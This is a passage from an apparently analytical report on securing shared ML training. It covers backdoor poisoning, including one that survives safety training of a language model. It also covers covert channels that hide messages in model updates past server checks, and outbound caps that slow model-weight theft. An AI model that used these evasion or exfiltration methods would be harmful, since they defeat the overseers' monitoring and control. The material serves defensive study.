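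- The first sends 0.10 + 5 + 2 = 7.10.
- The second sends 0.12 − 5 − 7 = −11.88.
- The third sends 0.60 − 2 + 7 = 5.60.

The three messages add up to 0.82, the correct total, because each shared number is added once and subtracted once. The server can compute the average, but the messages don't reveal that one participant's value was 0.60. Real systems use much larger random numbers and have a procedure for participants who drop out midway.

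A server using this protocol therefore cannot limit, filter or test individual updates, and if it later finds a backdoor, it cannot trace who sent it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation makes their attack easier. Masking protects a restricted site's update from a server that tries to inspect it, but also removes the other participants' best chance of catching a dishonest site.

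Cryptography can restore some of the checks. A participant can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about its update, such as "its length is below 1", without revealing anything else. Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) note that such systems support only limited kinds of check and often need public data to test against. Their system, SLVR, lets participants jointly check updates against their private data without revealing that data.

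### How many participants can an attacker control?

Many papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a large share of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that this was unrealistic. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of its participants would mean breaking into 250 million phones. They put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of participants for an attacker who alters training data and 0.01% for one who alters the updates, which requires deeper access to each phone.

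They then ran the strongest attacks they could devise within those limits, aiming to lower a model's overall accuracy rather than plant backdoors. When the server simply averaged the updates, altered data from 0.1% of participants reduced accuracy by at most 2 percentage points on three tasks. Altered updates from 0.01% of participants reduced it by 3.7, 9 and 10 points. When the server used one of the protective methods, attacks by even 1% of participants reduced accuracy by less than 1 point in most settings. A simple limit on the size of updates worked as well as much more elaborate rules.

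These results are a fair correction to the alarming ones, but they do not refute the 2018 findings. When the server only averaged the updates, eight participants out of 80,000 were enough to plant a backdoor. That is 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. A size limit makes the attack harder. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' test with size limits and noise, the attacker needed about 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. If 0.01% of all phones were malicious, only about one round in ten would include a malicious phone.

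A small group of organisations has less reason for comfort. If four cancer centres hold equal amounts of data, each contributes 25% of the average, so one dishonest centre far exceeds any of these thresholds. Shejwalkar and colleagues found altered data completely ineffective in groups of up to 100 organisations. They considered altered updates unlikely to be a major risk in such groups, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They didn't measure that risk, and their reasoning assumes that the software is trustworthy. A malicious supplier of training code, like the one in the previous section, could poison the updates of a hospital that has kept to its contract.

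### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases no practical test can detect a backdoor, so a better test may not catch what these defences miss. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get whatever answer it wants from the model by making a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

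To define "undetectable", let h be a model from honest training and h̃ one with a backdoor. Let T be any test that takes a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient T,

|P[T(h̃) = 1] − P[T(h) = 1]| ≤ ν(n).

Here n measures the strength of the cryptography, such as the length of the key, and ν(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1/n to any other fixed power. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some power of n. Such a test therefore flags backdoored models hardly more often than honestly trained ones.

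The paper has two main theorems, which differ in what the tester may see:

- If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored version that is undetectable to anyone who can only submit inputs and look at the answers. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.
- If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, there is a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with all the weights and the training data. This theorem covers one type of model, a network with a single hidden layer of random features.

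Nobody has proved either assumption, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. In the first theorem, the trigger has to contain a digital signature that only the key's owner can produce. Finding even one input on which the honest and backdoored models differ would mean forging a signature, so held-out testing is not a reliable defence, however many examples the tester uses.

The second theorem is more surprising, because the attacker runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with its random numbers. A customer who insists on proof that the supplier ran the right program could still receive a backdoored model. The proof would also have to cover where the random numbers came from.

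Neither theorem shows that every backdoor is undetectable. The first gives no guarantee against someone who reads the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from them. They described the second as a proof of concept. The first layer of its model stays random, whereas engineers usually train every layer. Whether the backdoor would survive further training was an open question. Both theorems also assume that the attacker supplies the whole model. A federated participant controls only one part of an average, and the theorems do not establish whether such a backdoor would survive the averaging.

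Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any neural network can be rebuilt so that further training leaves it unchanged. Retraining is therefore not guaranteed to remove a backdoor, although a recipient might well become suspicious if the weights never change.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the stronger kind of undetectability to any training method, provided that the training is followed by obfuscation, a step that ordinary training doesn't include. Obfuscation uses cryptography to scramble a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it.

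### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that remove backdoors without detecting them, which it compares to washing hands without checking for germs first. The idea comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last two digits of each answer. A saboteur has made it give wrong answers to a few secret questions, including 27 + 35. To find 27 + 35, the user picks a random number, say 61, and asks for 27 + 61, which is 88, and 35 − 61, which is 74 (−26 plus 100). The user then asks for 88 + 74 and gets 62, the correct answer. This works because the program received three questions that each look random instead of 27 + 35, and it answers most random questions correctly. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking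 the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The method works because sums follow a simple rule that lets the user rebuild one answer from others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for predictions whose true answers nearly follow a linear formula or a polynomial. In these cases the user cleans one answer at a time, but for another class of yes-or-no questions, including those a shallow decision tree can answer, the user can produce an entire clean model. None of these methods requires access to the weights. The three-weight risk score from the first section is a linear formula, so it could qualify if patients' real risks are also close to linear.

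An attacker can't undermine that condition because it is about the world, not the model. It is also the main limitation, because no one has a simple rule for rebuilding the right answer to a question in English from the answers to random other questions. Goldwasser and colleagues called their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real models.

### Accepting updates from strangers

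Some projects now train language models over the internet with anyone who has suitable hardware. These projects lack the contracts that bind hospitals in an alliance, and they have far fewer participants than projects that train phone keyboards. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). At least 70 participants contributed, each with eight or more data-centre processors, and they could join or leave without permission. The Bittensor blockchain coordinated the work.

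A program called a validator decides whose updates count. It uses a scoring system, Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) had introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* and tested on a smaller model. Gauntlet works as follows:

1. Quick checks show whether each update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the sender's copy of the model matches the shared one.
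2. For some of the participants, the validator measures the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying the update. If the error falls from 2.50 to 2.48, the score is 0.02.
3. The validator repeats the measurement on the text it assigned to that participant. An honest update should help more with this text than with random text. If it doesn't, the sender may have copied someone else's work.
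4. The scores feed into a ranking that builds up over many rounds, because the results of a single round are noisy.
5. The highest-ranked participants enter the average, up to 20 per round in the Covenant run. The validator first rescales their updates by length so that no single one dominates.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system averaged the updates from 16.9 of them. In the smaller run, the system also paid participants in proportion to their scores.

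Gauntlet is good at rejecting useless work, but its second and third steps measure only how well the model handles ordinary training text, so they can miss a backdoor just as held-out tests can. An update that improves the model on ordinary text and also adds a backdoor would earn a good score, and perhaps a payment. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that malicious behaviour could escape the scoring. Their simulations covered a participant who processed extra data and one who had fallen behind, but not one who submitted a poisoned update. They reported, without giving figures, that rescaling greatly reduced the influence of misbehaving participants.

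With 16.9 participants in the average, each accounts for about 6% of it. That is slightly more than the 5% that was enough for some backdoors in 2018 despite limits and noise. The two systems are too different for the threshold to carry over directly. Still, a Covenant participant with a good ranking can contribute round after round, whereas the server in federated learning picks phones at random. Lidin and colleagues also published the finished model, so a backdoor would have reached everyone who downloaded it.

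Pluralis, a research group, runs a network with a different design. According to its *What is Agora?*, each device holds one stage of the model (a group of consecutive layers), and several devices hold copies of the same stage. The stages pass intermediate results along a chain. The network's September 2026 training run produced a 13-billion-weight model from 62.4 billion tokens. Strangers may have played a modest part in such runs so far. During a run for an 8-billion-weight model, the dashboard showed outside contributors supplying 8% of the computing power and Pluralis the other 92%. But in *Agora*, an overview of the system, Pluralis expects that long runs will eventually attract people who join to disrupt them.

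*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, presents a method for rejecting bad contributions in networks split this way. Trusted computers between the stages compare each device's results with a running average of earlier ones. A device that deviates too far gets a warning, and five warnings lead to a ban. A long run of normal results cancels a warning, while an extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban. The group tested the method with up to 176 devices and on models of up to 4 billion weights. Its F1 score, which falls if it misses attackers or flags honest devices, was consistently above 90%.

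All the attacks in those tests tried to spoil the training, for example by sending noise or outdated results. SENTINEL caught the damaging ones most often, and Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that those it misses have a negligible effect on whether training succeeds. That proof offers little protection against a backdoor, because an attacker who plants one wants training to succeed. The method also assumes that honest operators run the first and last stages and that fewer than half the devices at any stage are malicious.

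### Measured attacks on shared language-model training

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested whether a participant who holds only a middle stage of a model, and so sees neither the text that enters the model nor the text that comes out, can plant a backdoor. The researchers split a model with 1 billion weights into four stages, gave one to the attacker and trained the model further on conversations about finance.

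The model learned the finance material about as well as it would have without the attack. But when a harmful request contained the trigger word, the share of safe answers fell from 80% to 6%. Additional safety training did not remove the backdoor, which still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. The experiment used one small model, and the attacker knew both the original model and how the network had divided it. Ersoy and colleagues left defences to future work, so the result doesn't show whether monitoring like SENTINEL's would have caught the attack.

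In another form of shared training, participants exchange text instead of weights. Each participant's model answers problems in mathematics or programming, and all the models train on the answers that score well. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) made one participant in four malicious. Its answers were correct but contained extra text, and because the scoring rewarded each answer as a whole, the honest models learned the extra text too.

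The honest models learned to insert a meaningless phrase almost 100% of the time within about 40 rounds of training. They also gave the false equation 2 + 2 = 5 in about 90% of the relevant answers. More than half of the programs they wrote eventually loaded a software library that the attacker chose and that could later turn malicious.

Blagoev and colleagues then tried two filters. One measures how likely the shared model would have been to write each answer, and it works best when all participants have the same model. The other uses a separate language model to judge the answers. Together, the filters stopped every attack except one that taught the models to write needlessly long answers, and stopping that one required a cap on length. The judge works because the poisoned contributions are readable text, in which it can detect a false equation, whereas a weight update contains no such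 text.

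## Hidden messages between participants in federated learning

A participant that can get a backdoor through the averaging step may also be able to send another participant a message the same way. Liang and Wang (2023), in *Covert Communication Based on the Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, imagine malicious software inside a hospital or a bank. The organisation keeps its important data physically isolated and sends out only its model, which goes to a trusted server that examines every submission. An accomplice has joined the same project as an ordinary participant and so receives the merged model after every round.

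Hiding messages in federated learning updates is close to the prisoners' problem, but harder for the sender and receiver. The server combines the sender's update with all the others before distributing the result, so the receiver gets only the mixture. The update that carries the message also has to work as a model update, because a participant whose model stops improving attracts attention.

### From single bits to a small picture

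Costa, Pinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Turning Federated Learning Systems into Covert Channels*, tampered only with the sender's training data. The sender trains on crafted examples that slightly change how the merged model responds, and the receiver looks for the change. The researchers ran the attack on a federated learning system. They described the channel as reliable, efficient and "extremely hard to counter", and reported that it did not affect the model's overall performance.

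Liang and Wang dismiss an earlier version of this method because it could transfer only 1 bit. That is a little harsh, since a sender can repeat the process, and the 2022 version transmits a sequence of bits. But sending data this way is slow because each bit requires retraining the shared model a little.

Later methods put the message into the weights directly. In *FL-Talk*, Chen and Koushanfar (2022) hid the message in the spectrum of the sender's weights, which is the set of frequencies found by treating the list of weights as a signal, like a sound wave. They reported that the receiver could extract the message correctly after averaging and that training still converged.

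*FedComm* (2022), which Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2023) later published in a journal, borrows coding techniques that telecommunications engineers use to recover weak signals from noise. The test was larger, with 100 participants and messages of up to 7,904 bits. The whole message arrived before the model had finished learning, with minimal disruption to training. Hitaj and colleagues also found that the method did not depend on the type of data or the design of the network.

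Liang and Wang used 20 participants and two standard small-image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects such as cars and aeroplanes). The sender nudges certain weights in a direction that stands for 0 or 1, repeating this over many rounds until the bit appears in the merged model. They sent a short text and a greyscale picture of Einstein's head, both without errors.

| Experiment | Participants | Model | Message | When it had arrived | Effect on accuracy |
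|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedComm | 100 | Several types | 96 to 7,904 bits | Before training converged | Minimal |
| Liang and Wang, text | 20 | Two-layer image classifier | 120 bits | Round 80 | Little |
| Liang and Wang, picture | 20 | ResNet18 image classifier | 11,040 bits | Round 200 | Little |

The text, "Do not answer! Do not answer!", is 29 characters long and would need 232 bits at the usual 8 bits per character. 120 bits would therefore hold only about half of it, unless Liang and Wang used a more compact code. At 8 bits per pixel, the picture would be about 37 pixels square.

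The effect on accuracy was small because the hidden picture occupied only 2,250 of ResNet18's roughly 11 million weights, or 0.02%. Training still converged when Liang and Wang turned half, and then all, of the participants into attackers. A server that monitors only for falling accuracy will therefore miss this attack.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team despite the surnames, describe a method in *Gradient Whispering in Decentralized Federated Learning* that hides information in the direction of the gradients, their size, or both, which increases the capacity. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy changed by less than 0.3%. Oddly, they present hidden communication as a response to federated learning's privacy problems, not as an attack on it.

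The most recent of these papers, *FLux* (Dmitrienko, Krauß and Mirsky, 2026), uses a mirrored version of the model to decode the message. Its three authors also worked on the memory backdoors of Luzon and colleagues, in which the reader is a dishonest server instead of another participant. FLux works from the first round of training, carries several bits per round and can be removed after use. It also works in both directions, so an accomplice outside a restricted site could tell the malicious software inside which records to look for. A cap on outbound data would not block those instructions.

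### Size, reliability and visibility

Averaging participants' weight updates weakens a hidden message without erasing it. The sender can compensate by making larger changes to its update, which are easier to detect, or by repeating each bit, which leaves room for fewer distinct bits.

A simplified calculation shows how steep these costs are. Suppose N participants count equally, and their honest updates to a certain weight vary randomly with standard deviation σ. In every round the sender adds s to its own update for that weight to signal a 1, or subtracts s to signal a 0. After n rounds, the message has moved the merged weight by ns/N, while chance has moved it by about σ√(n/N). How often the receiver reads the bit correctly depends on the ratio of the two:

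(s / σ) × √(n / N)

If s equals σ, the push is no bigger than ordinary variation. With 20 participants, the ratio after one round is then 0.22, and the receiver gets the bit right 59% of the time, barely better than chance. Reaching 99.9% takes about 190 rounds. It takes about 950 rounds with 100 participants, but only about 38 with four cancer centres. If the sender halves the push to be less conspicuous, the number of rounds needed quadruples in each case.

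The sender can spread the repetition over many weights instead of many rounds. This saves time but leaves fewer weights for the rest of the message.

Longer messages also need more reliable bits. If each bit is 99.9% reliable, a 96-bit message arrives intact about nine times in ten, whereas an 11,040-bit picture will contain about 11 errors. Errors in a picture may not matter much, but a single wrong bit makes a password or an encryption key useless. Hitaj and colleagues therefore used channel coding, which adds planned redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors, with less overhead than repeating the whole message.

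Liang and Wang's measurements fit the general pattern. With a single sender, the signal in the merged model weakened steadily as they increased the number of participants from 10 to 50. They suggested adding more attackers or sending each bit for longer.

Their estimates of capacity are less convincing. They calculate an average of 50 bits per round, which is close to the 55 they achieved with the picture. They also suggest that each bit might need only one round, which would allow 200,000 bits in 100 rounds, but they didn't test this. In the simplified calculation, sending a bit in one round with 99.9% reliability among 20 participants requires a push almost 14 times the size of ordinary variation. Using several weights per bit would reduce the push required, but also the number of bits that could be sent.

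All of this assumes the sender takes part in every round, as a hospital in a small alliance does but a phone usually doesn't. If a server picks 10 of 1,000 phones at random each round, the sender is picked about once in 100 rounds and needs about 4,000 rounds to take part 40 times. These channels therefore suit groups of organisations much better than networks of phones, even though the organisations are the ones with contracts and firewalls.

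Dmitrienko and colleagues add that earlier channels often need the sender and receiver to share a lot of information beforehand, need warm-up rounds, or leave lasting traces in the model. FLux requires only small shared keys. But it scales up the part of the update that carries the message so that the message survives averaging, much as Bagdasaryan and colleagues scaled up their backdoor. A server that limits the length of every update would work against that scaling.

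### How good the evidence of stealth is

In Cachin's theory, how stealthy a channel is depends on how much the warden knows about innocent messages. If a channel escapes detection in an experiment, a warden who knows more than the one tested might still detect it.

Liang and Wang assumed a server that checks each submitted model by comparing its length with those of the others, measuring the angle between models, and testing accuracy. The sender's model looked normal on all three checks. Its cosine similarity to the honest models was close to 1, the value for two lists of numbers pointing in the same direction, and so were the honest models' similarities to one another.

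That is weak evidence that the attacker would escape detection, because the comparison was between whole models, which are bound to be similar when every participant starts the round from the same weights. Suppose the shared model has length 100, and two participants send updates of length 1 in opposite directions, both at right angles to the model. The cosine similarity of the updates is −1, the lowest possible value, but that of the resulting models is 9,999/10,001, or about 0.9998. Comparing the updates would give the server a much more sensitive test. The comparison of lengths also used whole models, and it covered only rounds 5, 10 and 20, although the picture took 200 rounds to send.

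Liang and Wang also say they evaluated two published defences, FLAME and GAA, and found that neither prevents the communication, but they report no results for either. Their reported experiments cover only added noise and the three checks above.

They also did not try the protective averaging rules from the previous section, such as the median, although they discuss some of them. A median would not block the channel completely. In the earlier example, four honest participants send 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. If the fifth sends 0.90, the median is 0.11, and if it sends −0.90, the median is 0.10. An accomplice could in principle still tell the two apart, but the gap is only 0.01, compared with 0.36 under plain averaging, so the sender would have to repeat the message far more times.

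Liang and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions of gradient values before and after hiding the information. They used relative entropy and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, a quantity Kim and colleagues also measured.

When applied to single entries, both tests ignore the order of the values. They cannot distinguish (0.1, −0.2, 0.3) from (0.3, 0.1, −0.2), even though the order alone could carry a message. They also miss patterns between entries. Suppose an innocent message is a pair of independent fair coin tosses, and in a message that hides something the two coins always match. Each coin is still fair on its own, so the relative entropy for a single coin is zero. But a warden who looks at pairs will soon notice that heads never appears with tails.

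Their third measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, comes from image processing and compares the size of a change with the largest possible value. A score of 40 corresponds to a typical change of 1% of the peak, and a score of 50 to about 0.3%. Two pictures that differ this little usually look the same, but most entries in a gradient are far smaller than the largest one. If the peak is 1 and a typical entry is 0.01, a change of 1% of the peak is as large as the entry itself.

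A better check would follow each participant's weights over time. Repeating the message makes it readable after averaging, but also gives the server more data for detecting it, and the server sees the sender's updates before averaging weakens them. In the simplified calculation with 20 participants and 190 rounds, the signal is about 3 times the size of chance variation for the receiver and about 14 times in the server's record of the sender. Chance alone would rarely produce a deviation of more than 6 times anywhere among 11 million weights, so the server could find the affected weights without knowing in advance which ones to check.

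Liang and Wang propose a defence of this kind, in which the server records every weight change from every participant, but they think it would take too many resources to be practical. That seems too pessimistic for their own experiment, where storing a running total of each participant's changes to each of ResNet18's weights would take less than 1 gigabyte for all 20 participants. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, with 17 participants, the totals would take about 5 terabytes, which an organisation able to train such a model could probably afford.

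If the sender spreads each bit thinly over many weights, no single weight stands out, and the server would need to know the pattern to detect the message. Honest participants' updates also lean the same way round after round because their data stay the same, so a hospital with unusual patients could look like one sending hidden messages. Secure aggregation prevents the server from checking individual updates at all.

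### Noise and differential privacy

Differential privacy in federated learning usually involves clipping, the limit on update length described in the previous section, and then adding random noise. *FedComm* also examines clipping. Clipping alone can't erase a message, because it shrinks every entry in the update by the same factor. The message becomes weaker relative to the other participants' updates, so the sender has to repeat it more often.

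The effect of the noise depends on who adds it. When participants add their own, a dishonest sender can leave its noise out, and so can a dishonest supplier of training code. The honest participants' noise still makes a hidden message harder to read from the merged model, but nothing limits what the sender puts in its update.

A trusted server that adds noise to the sum of the updates can impose a strict limit. Let C be the maximum length of an update and zC the standard deviation of the noise on each entry. The formula for a noisy channel in the section on training code then gives a capacity that rises with the number of weights but never exceeds

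1 / (2z² ln 2) ≈ 0.72 / z² bits per round.

The limit doesn't depend on the size of the model, because in a larger model the sender has to divide the same permitted length among more weights and can change each one less. With z = 1, one participant can send at most 0.72 bits per round on average, even if it knows exactly what everyone else sent. FedComm's longest message would then need at least 11,000 rounds. With z = 0.1, the limit is 72 bits per round, and the same message could get through in about 110 rounds.

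Whether differential privacy makes a project safe from this channel depends on how strict its settings are. Two projects can both clip updates and add noise, yet one may allow a hundred times as much hidden data as the other. The noise at the stricter setting would also drown out the honest updates of a small group, as in the earlier example with four cancer centres.

Liang and Wang did test the channel with noise added to the sender's model at levels of 10%, 50% and 80%, where 100% would mean replacing the model with noise. The signal was weaker at the high levels, but they judged that the method still performed well at 50%. The message in this test was only five bits long, compared with 11,040 bits for the picture. They did not clip the updates, state what privacy guarantee the noise would provide or report how accurate the shared model remained. The test shows that the channel tolerates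 a good deal of noise, but it is weak evidence about differential privacy, which limits the size of each update and sets the amount of noise relative to that limit.

### A password, a document and a model

A password of 12 random characters, chosen from the 94 on a standard keyboard, contains about 79 bits. It fits into the shortest FedComm message, and at the rate at which Liang and Wang sent their picture, it would arrive within 40 rounds. A 256-bit encryption key would take no longer. Such a key can be worth more than its length suggests if the accomplice already has an encrypted file that it opens.

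An insider could use FedComm to leak a few chosen paragraphs but not an archive. FedComm's longest message is 988 bytes, or about 160 words of plain text, which could hold a patient's name, diagnosis and treatment. A ten-page document of 30,000 characters is 240,000 bits and would take more than 4,300 rounds at the picture's rate of 55 bits per round. Compression might reduce that to a third.

These rates are far too slow for copying a large model. The 1-terabyte model that Rinberg and colleagues use as an example contains 8 trillion bits. Sending it at 55 bits per round would take about 145 billion rounds, or more than 270,000 years at one round a minute. At the untested rate of 2,000 bits per round, it would still take more than 7,000 years.

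These rates come from small models, however, and none of the transmissions in the table passed through a large language model. Covenant-72B has about 6,500 times as many weights as ResNet18, which dates from 2015. FedComm's only language model is an LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. Transformers, the basis of today's large language models, had largely replaced LSTMs before FedComm appeared.

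Larger scale would help the sender in some ways. In a model with thousands of times more weights, the sender could repeat each bit in more places, so a message could be longer or fainter, or arrive in fewer rounds. Training across data centres also involves fewer participants than the 100 in FedComm, so other updates would dilute the sender's less.

Other changes would make hidden messages harder to send. In DiLoCo-style training, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which may add honest variation that obscures the message. The groups also exchange updates less often, which leaves fewer rounds in which to repeat a bit. Many projects compress their updates before sending them, which can remove the small changes that a careful sender would rely on. Putting the message in larger changes that survive compression makes it easier for the server to find.

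## Outbound data caps and the compression of stolen weights

An egress cap works because a large model's size makes it far slower to smuggle out than a password. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for such caps in 2024. Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) gives the example of a group of AI chips whose only outbound wire can carry 100 GB a day. Even an attacker who completely controls the chips can't remove data faster than that.

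Suppose a model's weights take up 1 TB, or 1,000 GB, and the site can send out at most 100 GB per day. Stealing the weights then takes at least 1,000 / 100 = 10 days, and only if the thief uses the whole cap, leaving none of it for customers. A thief who can risk using only a tenth of the cap needs 100 days.

An outbound data cap counts every bit that leaves, so it works even if nobody can tell stolen weights from ordinary output. The owner has to trust only the device that does the counting, which can be much simpler than the servers behind it. But the cap has to cover every connection, including those for backups and maintenance, and it doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk.

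A cap also only delays a theft, so somebody has to notice and respond in time. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) use a simple model in which the owner has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, so a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With a 10% daily chance of detection, a ten-day theft succeeds 35% of the time and a 100-day theft almost never. With a 0.1% daily chance, the figures are 99% and 90%, so slowing the thief achieves little when detection is this unlikely. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the model omits one advantage for the defender, since a thief who takes more each day is probably easier to detect.

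### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place, among more than 100 security measures introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes many of the other measures as established good practice but calls these controls experimental.

Anthropic wrote that it expected the limits to become so low over time that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". Unusual bandwidth use would also alert security systems, which could then block the traffic. The company reported an immediate benefit, because setting limits required it to find out how data was leaving its systems. It also described the controls as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks,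 which have no connection to the outside.

Anthropic meant its 2025 protections to stop criminals, activists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excluded state attackers who target it specifically and insiders with access to the systems that process weights. This leaves an odd gap, because an outbound data cap is most valuable against an attacker who has beaten every other defence, and the excluded groups are the most likely to do that.

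Later statements are more modest. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic said the controls make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, says that Anthropic's next report still listed the controls among ten security measures. Anthropic redacted that report's caveats about six of the ten without indicating which six. The company's descriptions of the controls also give no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

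Anthropic's public safety roadmap does not mention the caps, but it describes progress towards isolated networks. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that these would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had also built a prototype for checking that outputs come from a particular set of weights.

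### Room for the customers

A company that serves a model to the public can't set the cap below the amount of data its customers need. If they receive 1 TB of text a day, a cap of 100 GB would cut off nine-tenths of it.

Companies rarely publish their output volumes or model sizes, so outsiders estimate them. Rinberg put OpenAI's output at about 1 TB of text a day and the size of a frontier model at about 1 TB. At those sizes, a cap just large enough for the text would delay a theft by one day. Rinberg based the text estimate on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg converted this to 500 GB at 2 bytes per token, halved it to count only output, and multiplied by four because OpenAI is larger. However, 1 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 2 TB, not 500 GB. Correcting this raises the estimate to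 4 TB a day and shortens the delay to six hours.

A reader who commented on the post estimated daily output per data centre from Google's traffic, which was about 1 quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth of those were output and Google had ten data centres, each one sent out about 700 GB a day. Google's traffic had doubled in the previous two months, and eight more months of growth at that rate would multiply it by 16. The reader based model size on Elon Musk's statement that Grok-3 and Grok-4 have 3 trillion weights, which would take up 1.5 to 3 TB. The reader settled on wide ranges for both daily output and model size, and Rinberg largely agreed.

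| Estimate | Output per day | Size of the model | Fastest theft if the cap equals the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinberg, for OpenAI | 1 TB | 1 TB | 1 day |
| The same, with the arithmetic corrected | 4 TB | 1 TB | 6 hours |
| Reader's comment, for one data centre | 1–10 TB | 1–10 TB | 2.4 hours to 10 days |
| Brown and colleagues, for 100 million users | 3 TB | 3.6 TB | 29 hours |

The last row is based on Brown and colleagues' assumptions about a service similar to GPT-4, where each user receives ten pages of text a day. All four rows are rough estimates, and traffic has probably grown since. In all four, stealing the weights under a cap sized for ordinary text would take between a few hours and a few days.

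Another comment on Rinberg's post questioned the assumption behind these times, that a thief could use the whole cap. That would block every customer's request, and surely someone would notice if OpenAI failed for 24 hours. How much a thief can take therefore depends on how far the cap exceeds normal traffic, and on how long an obvious attack can continue before somebody stops it. If output averages 1 TB a day but the cap is 2 TB to cope with busy periods, a thief can still take 1 TB a day without delaying any replies.

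Companies also run copies of the same model in several data centres. A thief who has broken into ten of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish ten times faster. To prevent this, the owner would have to set the caps based on how much data can leave all the sites combined.

Images, sound and video make the problem much worse. Brown and colleagues estimate that ten pages of text take up 30 kilobytes, one image 1.5 megabytes, and half an hour of video more than a gigabyte. They suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the programs that produce the media. The link out of the language model's servers then needs to carry only text, so the owner can set a lower cap on it.

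A cap on outbound data does little to protect small secrets. Some organisations run a public model on their own computers with a private LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adapts the model to their work. Rinberg surveyed about 20 colleagues in AI safety on how much they used such systems and estimated that a team produces around 0.7 GB of output a day. An adapter is 10 to 200 MB, so at that rate a thief could extract it in about 20 minutes to seven hours. This matters for restricted training sites because they may be training such adapters.

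### Compressing the honest traffic

Greenblatt's proposal included compressing text before it leaves and restoring it on the other side, so that the cap could be lowered without cutting off customers. Text compresses better than weights because it is repetitive and predictable. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measures how far text written by language models can be compressed.

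One compression method needs identical copies of a small language model at both ends of the capped connection. For each token, the small model estimates the probability of every possible continuation. Arithmetic coding then uses about −log₂ p bits to encode a token with probability p, so a token to which the small model gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits. The better the small model predicts the large model's output, the smaller the message, and the customer still receives exactly the same text.

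An open model with 7 billion weights compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size. Adding adapters trained on particular topics, such as medicine or mathematics, halved that to 9%. The system has to choose the adapter before it has the reply, and choosing from the customer's question alone gave 10%.

Customers rarely need one exact wording, so the large model can also shorten its answer before it is compressed. On mathematics and programming problems, this reduced the compressed size to between 3.4% and 3.9% of the original, and the shortened answers did no worse in the tests. A summary would probably not satisfy a customer who asked for an essay.

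The table shows how long stealing 1 TB would take if customers' uncompressed output totaled 1 TB a day and the owner set the cap at exactly the compressed amount.

| Method | Compressed size | Fastest theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 day |
| Ordinary compression program (gzip) | 33% | 3 days |
| Small language model | 18% | 5–6 days |
| Small language model with adapters | 9–10% | 10–11 days |
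| Shortened answers | 3.4–3.9% | 26–29 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.4% | 250 days or more, if it always worked |

The last method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the site attempts the problem and then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, and a large model inside answers them. The servers inside can run the same small model to generate the same questions, so only the answers, ten bits in total, have to leave. In the experiments, the small model was Claude Haiku and the large one was Claude Opus.

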